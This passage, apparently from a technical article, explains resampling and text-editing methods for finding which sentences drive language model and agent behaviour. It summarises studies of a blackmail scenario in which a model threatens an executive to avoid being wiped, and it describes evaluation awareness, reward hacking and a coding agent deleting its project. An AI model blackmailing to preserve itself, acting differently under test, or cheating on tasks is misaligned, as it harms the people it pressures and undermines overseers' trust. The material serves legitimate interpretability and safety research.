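D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ], summed over every possible decision a

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The coding agent's deletion rate is 10% after different turns and 30% after the original one, so the divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.12 with natural logarithms.

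The measure can handle more than two outcomes, which suited a study with six, from accepting a shutdown to explicit blackmail. But it doesn't show whether an outcome became more or less likely. If replacing the turn had raised the deletion rate from 30% to 53%, the importance would also have been about 0.12. Because the measure can't fall below zero, chance differences push it upwards and don't cancel when a researcher averages over many sentences. For two groups of 100 rollouts with an evenly split yes-or-no outcome, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01. For a question like "does the agent delete the project?", a signed difference such as advantage is easier to interpret.

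### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance can understate a sentence's effect when the model later restates the removed idea. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before the idea stops reappearing.

The algorithm has the model rewrite everything from the original sentence onward. It then searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, the score goes up by one, and the model rewrites the text from that sentence on. The process ends when no new sentence is similar enough or when it reaches a preset maximum.

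For the coding agent, the researcher might remove "I am a failure" at step 7 and find "I clearly can't do this" at step 9. The next rewrite would start at step 9 and keep step 8. If nothing similar appeared after that, the resilience would be 1. Because each rewrite is random, another attempt might give 0 or 3, so only an average over many attempts is informative.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

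importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

This comes closer to the effect of removing the idea altogether, but an agent's later comments depend on what its tools return, which can bias the comparison. Suppose a researcher collects 100 runs that begin with a calm turn after the sixth error. In 40 of them the next repair works, and the agent never despairs or deletes anything. In the other 60 the test keeps failing. The agent calls itself a failure again in 45 of those 60 runs and deletes the project in 9 of the 45. It stays calm in the remaining 15 and deletes the project in 3 of them. When the test keeps failing, the deletion rate is 20% either way, so the self-criticism has no effect in this example.

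If the researcher discards the 45 runs in which the self-criticism returned, 55 remain, with 3 deletions (5%), compared with 12% over all 100 runs. The discarded runs were the ones in which the test kept failing, so the lower rate can't be attributed to removing the self-criticism alone. Rewriting the turn where the self-criticism returns is better than discarding the run, because the failed test stays in the transcript and only the comment on it changes. The researcher can also compare runs with the same test results.

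### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex reads that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Models in this position sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often contains statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the threat.

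The study used four open-weight models: two Qwen models, Nemotron Ultra (a version of Llama from Nvidia), and DeepSeek R1. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. A language model labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or declaring a wish to survive, and also classified the final responses.

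Plain counterfactual importance was about equal for all the roles, but the measures that account for returning ideas differed between them. Declarations of self-preservation were the easiest sentences to remove in all four models, disappearing after about 1 to 4 interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Chance alone would produce 0.01 in two groups of 100 such outcomes, so these figures are better read as "no visible effect" than as an exact size. Sentences that made a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

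Inserting declarations of self-preservation into the reasoning gave the same answer. The blackmail rate barely changed, whether the sentences were hand-written or resampled.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part in current models. Their methods analyze only text, and a model's internal processing may not match what it writes. They still consider the result informative, arguing that a model has to work through much of a complicated decision in writing. Most of their experiments also use only a few specific prompts, so the result may not extend beyond blackmail.

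The experiment also leaves Alex's situation unchanged, since the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout. One of the researchers' example plans, threatening to expose Kyle unless he cancels the wipe, already includes the aim of surviving. So the result is evidence against the declarations causing the blackmail, but a model could pursue survival without saying so.

### Influence that builds up gradually

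Some influences never appear as a sentence that a researcher could remove, but transplant resampling, the method used in the earlier experiment with the professor's hint, can show how they develop. Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they then took one piece of reasoning written with the hint and moved it to the version without the hint, first one sentence of it, then two, and so on to the end. They ran the model forward 100 times from each point.

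The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model seemed to make a series of slightly biased choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. The 40 questions included only those where the hint worked, and Macar and colleagues note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time.

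Any search that tests one step at a time can miss gradual influence. Suppose 20 steps each raise the chance of deletion by 2 points, for a total of 40 points. With 100 rollouts at each position, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two neighbouring positions is about 14 points when the rate is near 50%, so a researcher could easily conclude that no step mattered. Detecting a 2-point effect reliably would take nearly 10,000 rollouts per position.

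This may be common in long reasoning. Du and colleagues studied how a small Qwen model arrived at wrong answers to mathematics problems. With thinking mode on, the model reached the wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and through one sudden jump in 24%. With thinking mode off, sudden jumps were somewhat more common than gradual shifts.

A researcher might suspect that an agent makes frequent deletions because its instructions say this is the last chance to fix the project. They could take a run made with that line, remove the line, keep the agent's first ten turns and let it continue. If deletions stayed frequent, the pressure would already have shaped those turns. Repeating this with the first five turns, or the first two, would show when that happened.

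### The number of runs

Running 100 rollouts from each sentence of a 100-sentence piece of reasoning takes 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout regenerates about half the text on average, so the total is roughly equal to 5,000 complete texts. The blackmail study covered 80 texts, which would take 800,000 rollouts if each had 100 sentences, not counting the repeated rewriting for resilience.

Resampling takes longer for agents because their tools have to run too. Sampling 100 rollouts from each step of a 40-step run produces 4,000 rollouts, averaging about 20 further steps each. That is about 80,000 model calls, most of them followed by a tool call. At 30 seconds a step, running them one after another would take about four weeks. Long reasoning also slows resampling. Du and colleagues found that responses with thinking on ran to hundreds of steps, sometimes over 1,000, and they left out those with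 more than 600.

Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, and suggest concentrating on the most promising positions. One way is to test every tenth sentence first, then every position inside the stretch where the outcome changed most. At 100 rollouts per position, a 100-sentence text would need 1,100 rollouts for the first 11 positions and 900 for the next nine, a total of 2,000 instead of 10,000. This approach would miss a rise and fall within one of the other stretches.

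Another design uses many texts and resamples each one only a few times. For their hiring study, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé and applicant name, and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences from all the texts and averaged their effects. This revealed shifts of a few percentage points in the chance of an interview. For one résumé, writing "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance by 4.9 points, and for another, noting that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9. Because these results are averages, they suit questions about an agent's habits better than questions about one lost project.

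### What closed models still allow

Resampling a whole turn requires only the original request, so it works even on hosted models that reject edits. The newest Claude models tie each block of hidden reasoning to the exact text before it, but cutting the transcript after the sixth error and asking for the next turn doesn't change anything before the remaining blocks. The new turn comes with its own reasoning, and the agent can continue from it as long as the harness sends that reasoning back unaltered. Anthropic tells developers to "only add to a conversation", and this kind of resampling does only that after the cut. The researcher can also edit the latest tool result before the model responds to it, because the link to earlier text affects only reasoning that comes after a change.

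Researchers can't resample from the middle of a turn with Claude models from 4.6 onwards, because these models reject a partly written reply. The reasoning, the comment and the tool call have to be sampled together, so if calm comments come with calm reasoning, the researcher can't tell which of them saved the project. Researchers can't rewrite the reasoning either. According to Anthropic, the readable version is a summary written by a different model, and the API ignores any text a developer adds to a block returned without its summary. Dreadnode reports that requests with edited reasoning fail.

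OpenAI's hosted models have similar limits. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight models return their full reasoning and its hosted models do not. OpenAI's documentation is less clear about continuing a partly written reply. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a user answers that the model always begins a new message, which may or may not carry on from the old one. By contrast, LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to a library that connects to many providers, shows DeepSeek's chat model accepting a reply started by the developer, though the example dates from 2024.

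Sentence-by-sentence experiments like the blackmail study therefore need models that researchers can run themselves or providers that accept partly written reasoning. With open weights, a researcher can cut the text at any token, change the reasoning and choose the sampling settings. Anthropic doesn't let users change the temperature or top-p cut-off on recent Claude models, so researchers can't adjust how random the samples are.

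Hosted models can also change during an experiment. Anthropic describes a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for long enough. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and chose tools oddly. If a researcher had collected the calm runs before such a bug and the despairing runs during it, the two groups would have differed for reasons unrelated to the comment. Researchers can protect against this by alternating between the groups and rerunning the unedited baseline on the same days.

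Routing can cause the same kind of problem. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, warns that not all of them enforce Anthropic's check on Claude Fable 5.1 yet, so an edited transcript might work on one request and fail on the next.

Repeating someone else's experiment is harder still. On four of the newest Claude models, hidden reasoning works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic introduced this restriction partly to stop leaked transcripts from exposing private information. If a second team replays a published transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the hidden reasoning without an error, and the agent continues without it. The response lists the dropped blocks, but the team can't restore them.

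## Inserting hand-written text

Typing a sentence into a transcript is much quicker than resampling. A researcher who wants the coding agent to stay calm after its sixth error can write one calm comment and insert it into every run, even if the agent would rarely write such a comment itself.

Macar and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues as an early example of hand-written edits. Researchers have used such edits to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that its answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. In a typical test, they plant a mistake in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning may have played no part in the answer, or the model may have ignored or corrected the mistake.

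*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more careful version. GPT-5 makes small changes to a model's own correct reasoning, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that the text implies a wrong answer without stating it. The edited reasoning keeps the model's style and length. The edit may still be off-policy, because the model didn't make that mistake at that point.

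### Hand-written and resampled sentences compared

Macar and colleagues tested how much a sentence's origin matters by inserting sentences into models' reasoning in two scenarios, the blackmail scenario with Alex and Kyle and one involving whistleblowing. They used sentences that might deter a model from exposing someone's private information. Each one raised an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern or a question, or called for a pause.

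The team wrote some off-policy sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in different runs. They got the on-policy sentences by resampling at the point of the edit.

The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, whichever source they came from. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, pushed more consistently in one direction, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

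Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate response to each inserted sentence by comparing the 128 characters before it with the 128 after. They recorded "no effect" if the model continued as if the sentence weren't there, "acknowledgment" if it responded to the sentence but kept its approach, and "plan shift" if it substantially changed its approach.

| Scenario | Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift |
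|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Hand-written | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail | Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Hand-written | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Same model, different run | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
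| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored hand-written sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but the two kinds changed the model's plan at almost the same rate. Most of the difference was in acknowledgments. In the whistleblowing scenario, the gap in plan shifts was wider but still modest, at about 9 percentage points. If nearly two thirds of the hand-written sentences changed the model's plan, it is surprising that they barely changed how often it resorted to blackmail.

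One possible reason is that the changes didn't last. A window of 128 characters holds only about 20 words, and Macar and colleagues report that models often overwrote off-policy sentences soon afterwards.

The "plan shift" label also doesn't record the direction of the shift. In one of the paper's examples, a model was considering the fact that only Kyle could start the wipe. After the hand-written sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it considered telling others about Kyle's affair so that they would remove him first. This is a plan shift, but not the intended kind. In another example, the model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" and then turned to warning the board about strategic risks. If hand-written sentences shift plans in both directions, their effects on the final decision could cancel out, though two examples can't show how often this happens.

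### What makes a sentence easy to ignore

Those two examples also differ in how specific they are. "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea that Kyle's lover might use his passcode to interfere, whereas "Is this really the right approach?" would fit almost anywhere. A sentence that researchers reuse in many transcripts has to be general, while a resampled sentence can respond to what the model has just written.

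The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. When the whole prefix is visible, identical words have the same effect whoever wrote them, so the advantage of resampled sentences must come from their wording and how well it fits the context. A researcher who read the transcript closely and typed an equally specific objection might do just as well.

In the closest test of this, an AI agent used the model's token probabilities to construct sentences, but these still worked less well than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. One explanation, which they did not test, is that stock phrases such as "But I'm not sure" are fairly probable at many points but have little to do with the current plan.

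The comparison may also favour resampling because of where the sentences are inserted. Researchers can insert a hand-written sentence anywhere, but if a model is far from doubting its reasoning at some point, a batch of candidates may contain no doubtful sentence to insert there. If researchers leave out such points, the resampled sentences will be concentrated where the model was already close to changing its mind.

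In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues give two possible reasons why models ignore off-policy text, which they label "not me" and "not relevant". Sentences from the same model's other runs help to separate the two because they are in the model's own style. If models mainly rejected unfamiliar writing, they should have ignored these sentences less often than sentences from other models. In the blackmail scenario, they ignored them slightly more often. In the whistleblowing scenario, they ignored them less often, but they ignored hand-written sentences least often of all the off-policy types. Overall, the results fit "not relevant" better.

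Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detect changes to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy. This also counts against the idea that models recognize inserted text as "not me". Models sometimes even adopt hand-written text as their own. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a first-person thought into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The thought included an instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list and described this as "my own decision". The model repeated that phrase and then planned a list without Lincoln.

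### Mathematics problems

The pattern was different when Macar and colleagues repeated the test on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Models ignored 9.2% of hand-written sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Hand-written sentences also produced more plan shifts, 64.7% compared with 55.1% for resampled sentences.

Resampled sentences averaged 3.84, against 3.49, on a separate score from 0 to 5 for the size of the local effect. This score can't be measuring the same thing as the labels. If sentences labelled as having no effect scored 0, the resampled sentences could average at most 0.677 × 5, or about 3.4, even if all the others scored 5.

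Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A reminder to check a calculation makes sense at almost any point in a solution, whereas a question about ethics needs a plan to refer to. The coding agent's task has elements of both. A typed remark about the bug might affect the agent much more than one about its mood, so hand-written text may not all be equally weak.

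### Steering experiments with the opposite result

Another team compared similar methods for a different purpose. They wanted to steer a model, or change what it does, by editing its reasoning as it wrote. In their experiments, off-policy text usually worked best and on-policy resampling was ineffective.

They tried three methods. In random insertion, they put a prepared sentence into the reasoning at random places, on average once every tenth of its length. In targeted substitution, they cut the text off when a listed word appeared and put in a prepared sentence. In resampling, when a listed word appeared, they had the model rewrite the passage up to ten times, stopping once it contained no listed words.

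The team applied these methods to several kinds of behaviour:

- **Blackmail.** The aim was to make DeepSeek R1 less likely to blackmail someone. The listed words included "leverage" and "pressure".
- **Evaluation awareness.** A Nemotron model had learned in training to add type hints, which state what kind of data a piece of code expects, when it saw signs of a test, and to leave them out otherwise. The aim was to make it behave as if it were in real use. The list included "Wait, but" and "However", which often come before a change of mind.
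- **Reward hacking.** This means getting credit for a task by cheating. The list included "cheat" and "expected.json", a file name that refers to expected outputs.

Random insertion usually worked best, and targeted substitution worked better only for reward hacking. Resampling was ineffective even when the team allowed more interventions. They concluded that a model already heading towards a behaviour tends to reword the passage and do the same thing.

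### Why the results differ

The model and the scenario are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both teams tested a version of DeepSeek R1 on blackmail. The choice of position doesn't explain much either. Macar and colleagues found that resampling had the same advantage when they intervened at random positions, and the other team found that random positions usually worked better than targeted ones.

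More importantly, the teams meant different things by resampling. Macar and colleagues selected sentences that expressed a wanted meaning, such as doubt, while the steering team rejected passages that contained unwanted words. Rejecting words can leave the unwanted idea in place. For example, a model can avoid the word "leverage" and still write that Kyle wouldn't want his wife to find out.

There is also a mathematical limit on what such a filter can do. Let A be the set of rewrites that pass the filter, and let y be the outcome the researcher wants. Then

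P(y | c, X ∈ A) = P(y and X ∈ A | c) / P(X ∈ A | c) ≤ P(y | c) / P(X ∈ A | c)

Suppose the model would avoid blackmail in 10% of runs from a given point, and half of all rewrites pass the filter. After filtering, the model can avoid blackmail in at most 10% / 0.5 = 20% of runs. In the steering experiments, most removals took only one or two attempts, which suggests that many rewrites passed. If only one rewrite in twenty contains an ethical doubt, selecting those rewrites could raise the rate from 10% to as much as 100%. The actual increase depends on how much the doubt affects the model's later actions.

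This limit follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it applies to every on-policy selection. A filter that rejects little therefore can't change much in one step. The limit doesn't prove that the choice of filter caused the disagreement, since neither team tried both filters on the same reasoning.

The number of insertions may also matter. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence, while random insertion could add several to the same piece of reasoning. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of changing the model's course, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten sentences does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so sentences with small individual effects could together steer the model strongly. The steering team varied the number of interventions, but without a version that selected for meaning, we can't tell from their results how much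 repetition contributed to the disagreement. Repetition wasn't always necessary, since a single substitution was enough in one evaluation-awareness example.

That substitution, "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation", directly states the conclusion the team wanted. The hand-written sentences in the blackmail study were often as mild as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the content of inserted text can matter. They had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a small maze described in text. At 240 points in its reasoning, they added a sentence and made the model choose a direction immediately.

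One version of the sentence said that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given its original move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. In a related test, Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision. The model then gave the move from that decision an average probability of 60 to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they inserted, and gave its original move 13 to 17%.

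A model can follow off-policy text closely when the text names an action. However, the model in the maze had to answer immediately, so it couldn't correct the inserted sentence. When Kang and colleagues altered a digit in a model's reasoning and let the model finish, it usually caught the error. Steering text repeated throughout the reasoning might keep overriding such corrections, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

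The two teams also had different goals. Steering only has to change the agent's behaviour. If a researcher types "I must not delete any files" into the coding agent's turn, the project will probably survive, even if the agent originally deleted files because it misread its instructions. The sentence would be a useful safeguard, but the researcher would learn nothing from it about why the agent deleted the files. The success of random insertion is therefore a good reason to try hand-written text for steering, but it doesn't show that such text measures the influence of the agent's ordinary thoughts.

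### Corrections from a model that knows the answer

Some tools for debugging agents have another language model write the replacement text. They give that model the failed run and often the right answer.

*CausalFlow* asks for three corrections to each step and marks the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. The request includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. In an additional test that left the answer out, the success rate of individual corrections fell by 21 percentage points on difficult web-search questions and by 6 points on medical ones, barely changed on school mathematics, and rose by 6 points on programming problems. Some of the corrections in the search tasks therefore probably worked because whoever wrote them knew the answer.

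Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, apply a similar idea to systems of several cooperating agents. Their analyzer, a language model, sees the whole failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. It goes through the run from the beginning, replacing one action at a time and continuing the run from there. The "decisive error" is the earliest step whose correction leads to success:

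t* = the smallest t for which Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) = 1

Here Ω is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and R(τ, t, a′ₜ) is the run that results from replacing the action at step t of run τ with the corrected action a′ₜ.

The earliest correctable step may not contain an error at all. Suppose the coding agent begins by listing the files in its project, which is perfectly sensible, and goes on to fix the bug in only 10% of runs. If the agent writes this first step again, the success rate stays at 10%. Now an analyzer that knows where the bug is replaces the listing with a command that opens the right file at the right line, and success rises to 90%. We can separate two quantities:

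harm done by the original step = 10% (agent rewrites it) − 10% (original kept) = 0 points

benefit of the correction = 90% (analyzer corrects it) − 10% (original kept) = 80 points

The correction shows that a better first step could have rescued the run, which is a weaker claim than saying the original step caused the failure. Shah's method of resampling from the agent's own policy measures the harm, but it can't find improvements the agent would never generate.

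Zhang and colleagues tell the analyzer to change as little as possible and not to reveal the complete solution. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because even a small hint can lead an agent to the right approach.

They also corrupt one action in a successful run and label that step as the decisive error if the new run fails. The cause is easier to defend here because the team inserted the error. But the agent might never make that mistake itself, so these runs show which errors could cause a failure, not which ones usually do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report a further criticism from other researchers, who argue that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before the inserted error can change as well.

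### Recovery by chance

An agent that failed once may succeed on another attempt without any help. If it has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, there is about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of three useless corrections will appear to work. In a 40-step run, *CausalFlow*'s rule would then mark about 11 steps as responsible. AgenTracer's search for the earliest success has the same weakness. With one useless correction per step, it would have a 65% chance of finding a "decisive error" within the first ten steps.

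Chance recovery varies widely between tasks. *MASIF* (2026) compares corrected steps with replays that keep the original step. In one group of mathematics runs, replaying alone turned 42.1% of failures into successes, and corrections brought no clear additional benefit. Corrections helped substantially in four of the seven groups.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) found much less spontaneous recovery in web tasks. Restarting from the beginning repaired only 6.9% of failures within three attempts. Yet a single rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, even at temperature 0. Many of the other reruns must have failed in a different way, so the disappearance of an error doesn't mean the agent completed the task.

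Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for chance by subtracting the success rate of a placebo. For a replacement action a′ at step t, they calculate

causal repair = mean of Y(t, a′) − mean of Y(t, aₜ)

Y is 1 if the continued run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The placebo puts the agent's original action aₜ back in the same place and reruns the agent from there. Each mean comes from five runs. Canale and Soulis also remove free text from the replacement action, so that the model proposing it can't pass instructions to the agent.

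Canale and Soulis tested this on 62 failures from which agents rarely recovered unaided. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, which is good evidence that the replacements helped. But the placebo keeps the original action, so the score measures how much a correction helps, not how much harm the original step did. Canale and Soulis also say that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause of the failure.

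### Which model finishes the run

The effect of a correction also depends on what the agent does next. *CausalFlow* reran the later steps on only one of its four benchmarks, the programming one. On the other three, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. A manual check of a small sample from the two search benchmarks confirmed 91% and 86% of the repairs that could be judged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about why an agent failed need evidence from actual runs, or at least from an estimator validated against them.

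Running the correction with a different model can also mislead. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, looked for the best single-step repairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Repairs chosen by how well they worked for the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the small model a success rate 25 percentage points lower than repairs chosen using its own runs. In one failed run, the best repair for both models was to go to the fridge, but at step 0 for the small model and step 20 for the larger one. The larger model already succeeded from step 0 without help, so a correction there did not help it. A researcher who used the larger model to locate the problem would have picked the wrong part of the small model's run.

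Using the small model's own runs, Liao and Liang also tried the acceptance rules from *CausalFlow* and AgenTracer, and a rule that requires two successes in three runs. Repairs chosen by these rules had success rates 23 to 58 points lower than those chosen by their average benefit over many runs. The rules accept any correction that passes, whether it works most of the time or passed by luck.

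## Deleting error messages and failed attempts

A researcher can also remove text from a transcript. If six errors in a row led the coding agent to delete its project, removing some of the failures should make the agent delete it less often. But each failure left both a failed call written by the model and an error message returned by the environment.

Before deleting an error message, the researcher has to check whether the environment could have behaved as the edited transcript shows. A test could have failed with a milder error or timed out, but a test runner rarely produces no output when a test fails. Before deleting a call, the researcher has to check whether the model could have written the later turns without it. If the agent's fourth repair builds on its third, the agent would probably not have made the fourth at that point without the third. Deleting the third therefore makes the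 fourth off-policy, even though the model wrote every word of it.

### References to missing text

Later turns often refer to earlier ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier chat replies with the placeholder "[Response provided]" and kept the user's messages. In one conversation from their data, a user asked for references and later wrote "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, a model can't tell which reference the user means. They estimate that 36.4% of user messages in such conversations need no earlier context. The share is probably lower for an agent's turns, since most tool calls respond to the result just before them.

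Suppose a researcher deletes the coding agent's first five error messages, and the agent's sixth turn reads "Same import error as before, so the path must be wrong." The earlier import error is no longer in the transcript, so the researcher has changed more than the number of errors. The agent might guess what the error was, ignore the remark, or conclude that something is wrong with the transcript.

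In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. In one response, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", though it had not written that text. Huang and colleagues found this response in a spot check, so it doesn't show how often models react this way. But an agent that treats nonsense as its own writing has a new reason to criticize itself, which would spoil a study of self-criticism.

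### Why small models repeat a failed call

Deleting the error message and deleting the call can have very different effects on the next step. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a record of a failed call changes the chance that a model writes the same call again. Let C be the transcript before the call, a the failed call and e its error message. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + e)

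A positive G means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, which is why harnesses keep the record. If the record instead raises the probability of a repeat from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, G is log 0.001 − log 0.1, or about −4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Gumaan splits the change into two parts by replacing the error message with a neutral reply n, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked:

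copying = log P(a | C + a + n) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C + a + e) − log P(a | C + a + n)

−G = copying + meaning

The copying term measures the effect of the call's wording appearing in the transcript, and the meaning term measures the additional effect of the error message. If models used the information in error messages, the meaning term would be large and negative.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on calls to simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. The gain was negative for every model and averaged −17.38 nats, or about one nat per token of the call. Copying accounted for 83% of this. The meaning term was small and positive, so the error message's meaning also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because the message named the tool and the faulty argument again. Gumaan also had three of the models repair short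 Python programs, where the error message's meaning slightly discouraged repetition, but copying was again far stronger.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other models never repeated the failed call exactly.

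Gumaan found that cutting the error message to a bare category, or adding a hint about the right argument, left the model about as likely to repeat the failed call. Quoting the call in the message, as Python's error reports often do, made repetition more likely by 0.71 nats. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so most of the benefit came from removing the call's wording.

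These measurements have two important limits. The models were far smaller than those behind most serious coding agents, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. The failing calls were also artificial, because Gumaan made them by altering correct calls, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

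An effect this large means the calls were initially very unlikely. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can rise by 17.38 nats only if it starts below about 1 in 35 million. An agent would almost never write exactly that faulty call. If it had a 20% chance of writing a faulty call, the probability could rise at most fivefold, or 1.6 nats. An agent's own mistakes may well make repetition more likely too, but the average of 17.38 nats can't apply to mistakes it makes often.

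### Deleting the whole attempt

Deleting the failed call along with its error message might help, since the call's wording causes most of the harm. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for deleting both. Suppose a task takes T tool calls, and each fails with probability ε₀ in a clean transcript and ε₁ in one that contains a failed attempt. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε₀)ᵀ with a clean transcript and (1 − ε₁)ᵀ with a failed attempt in it. According to Gumaan, Yang fitted this model to a set of real software problems and found ε₁ to be 7.1 times ε₀. With ten calls and a clean failure rate of 1%, the chance of success would be 90% in a clean transcript and 48% after a failure.

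Gumaan tested the remedy on a model's own errors. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and taking up to six steps per task.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript keeps the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
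| The same, but the decoder blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The harness deletes the whole attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt produced by far the most repetition. An agent that makes one successful call and then the same bad call five times has a repeat rate of 80%, so the agent in this group repeated itself almost as much as the measure allows. Deletion restored the exact transcript that had led to the mistake, and with greedy decoding an agent given the same transcript makes the same call.

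The two accounts differ because, in Yang's model, a retry from a clean transcript is a fresh draw with the original failure rate. This is roughly true with random sampling. If the agent writes a certain bad call 70% of the time at that point, it will write it again in about 70% of clean retries. A researcher who deletes the latest attempt and lets the agent continue is resampling, as long as no later turns remain.

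The description of the failure worked better because it changed the transcript without including the bad call. The harness could also plausibly supply such a description, so the researcher doesn't have to write text as if the model had produced it. But with only 24 tasks, its 15-point advantage over the standard transcript could be due to chance, while the 49-point disadvantage of deletion is too large for that. Neither edit helped the agent solve more tasks. About 18% of its actions were ordinary prose instead of tool calls, which no change to the record of failures would fix.

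This is the only test in Gumaan's study of a model's own errors, and it covers one very small model. It also measures repetition, not whether a record of failures makes an agent more likely to delete a project.

### Records of failure in larger models

Larger models are also sensitive to failed attempts, though the evidence comes from reasoning problems without tools. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a problem with a wrong solution and asked them to check it for errors before writing their own. The wrong solutions, sampled from strong open-weight models, still typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20%. On hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 59% to 21% and GPT-5 from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

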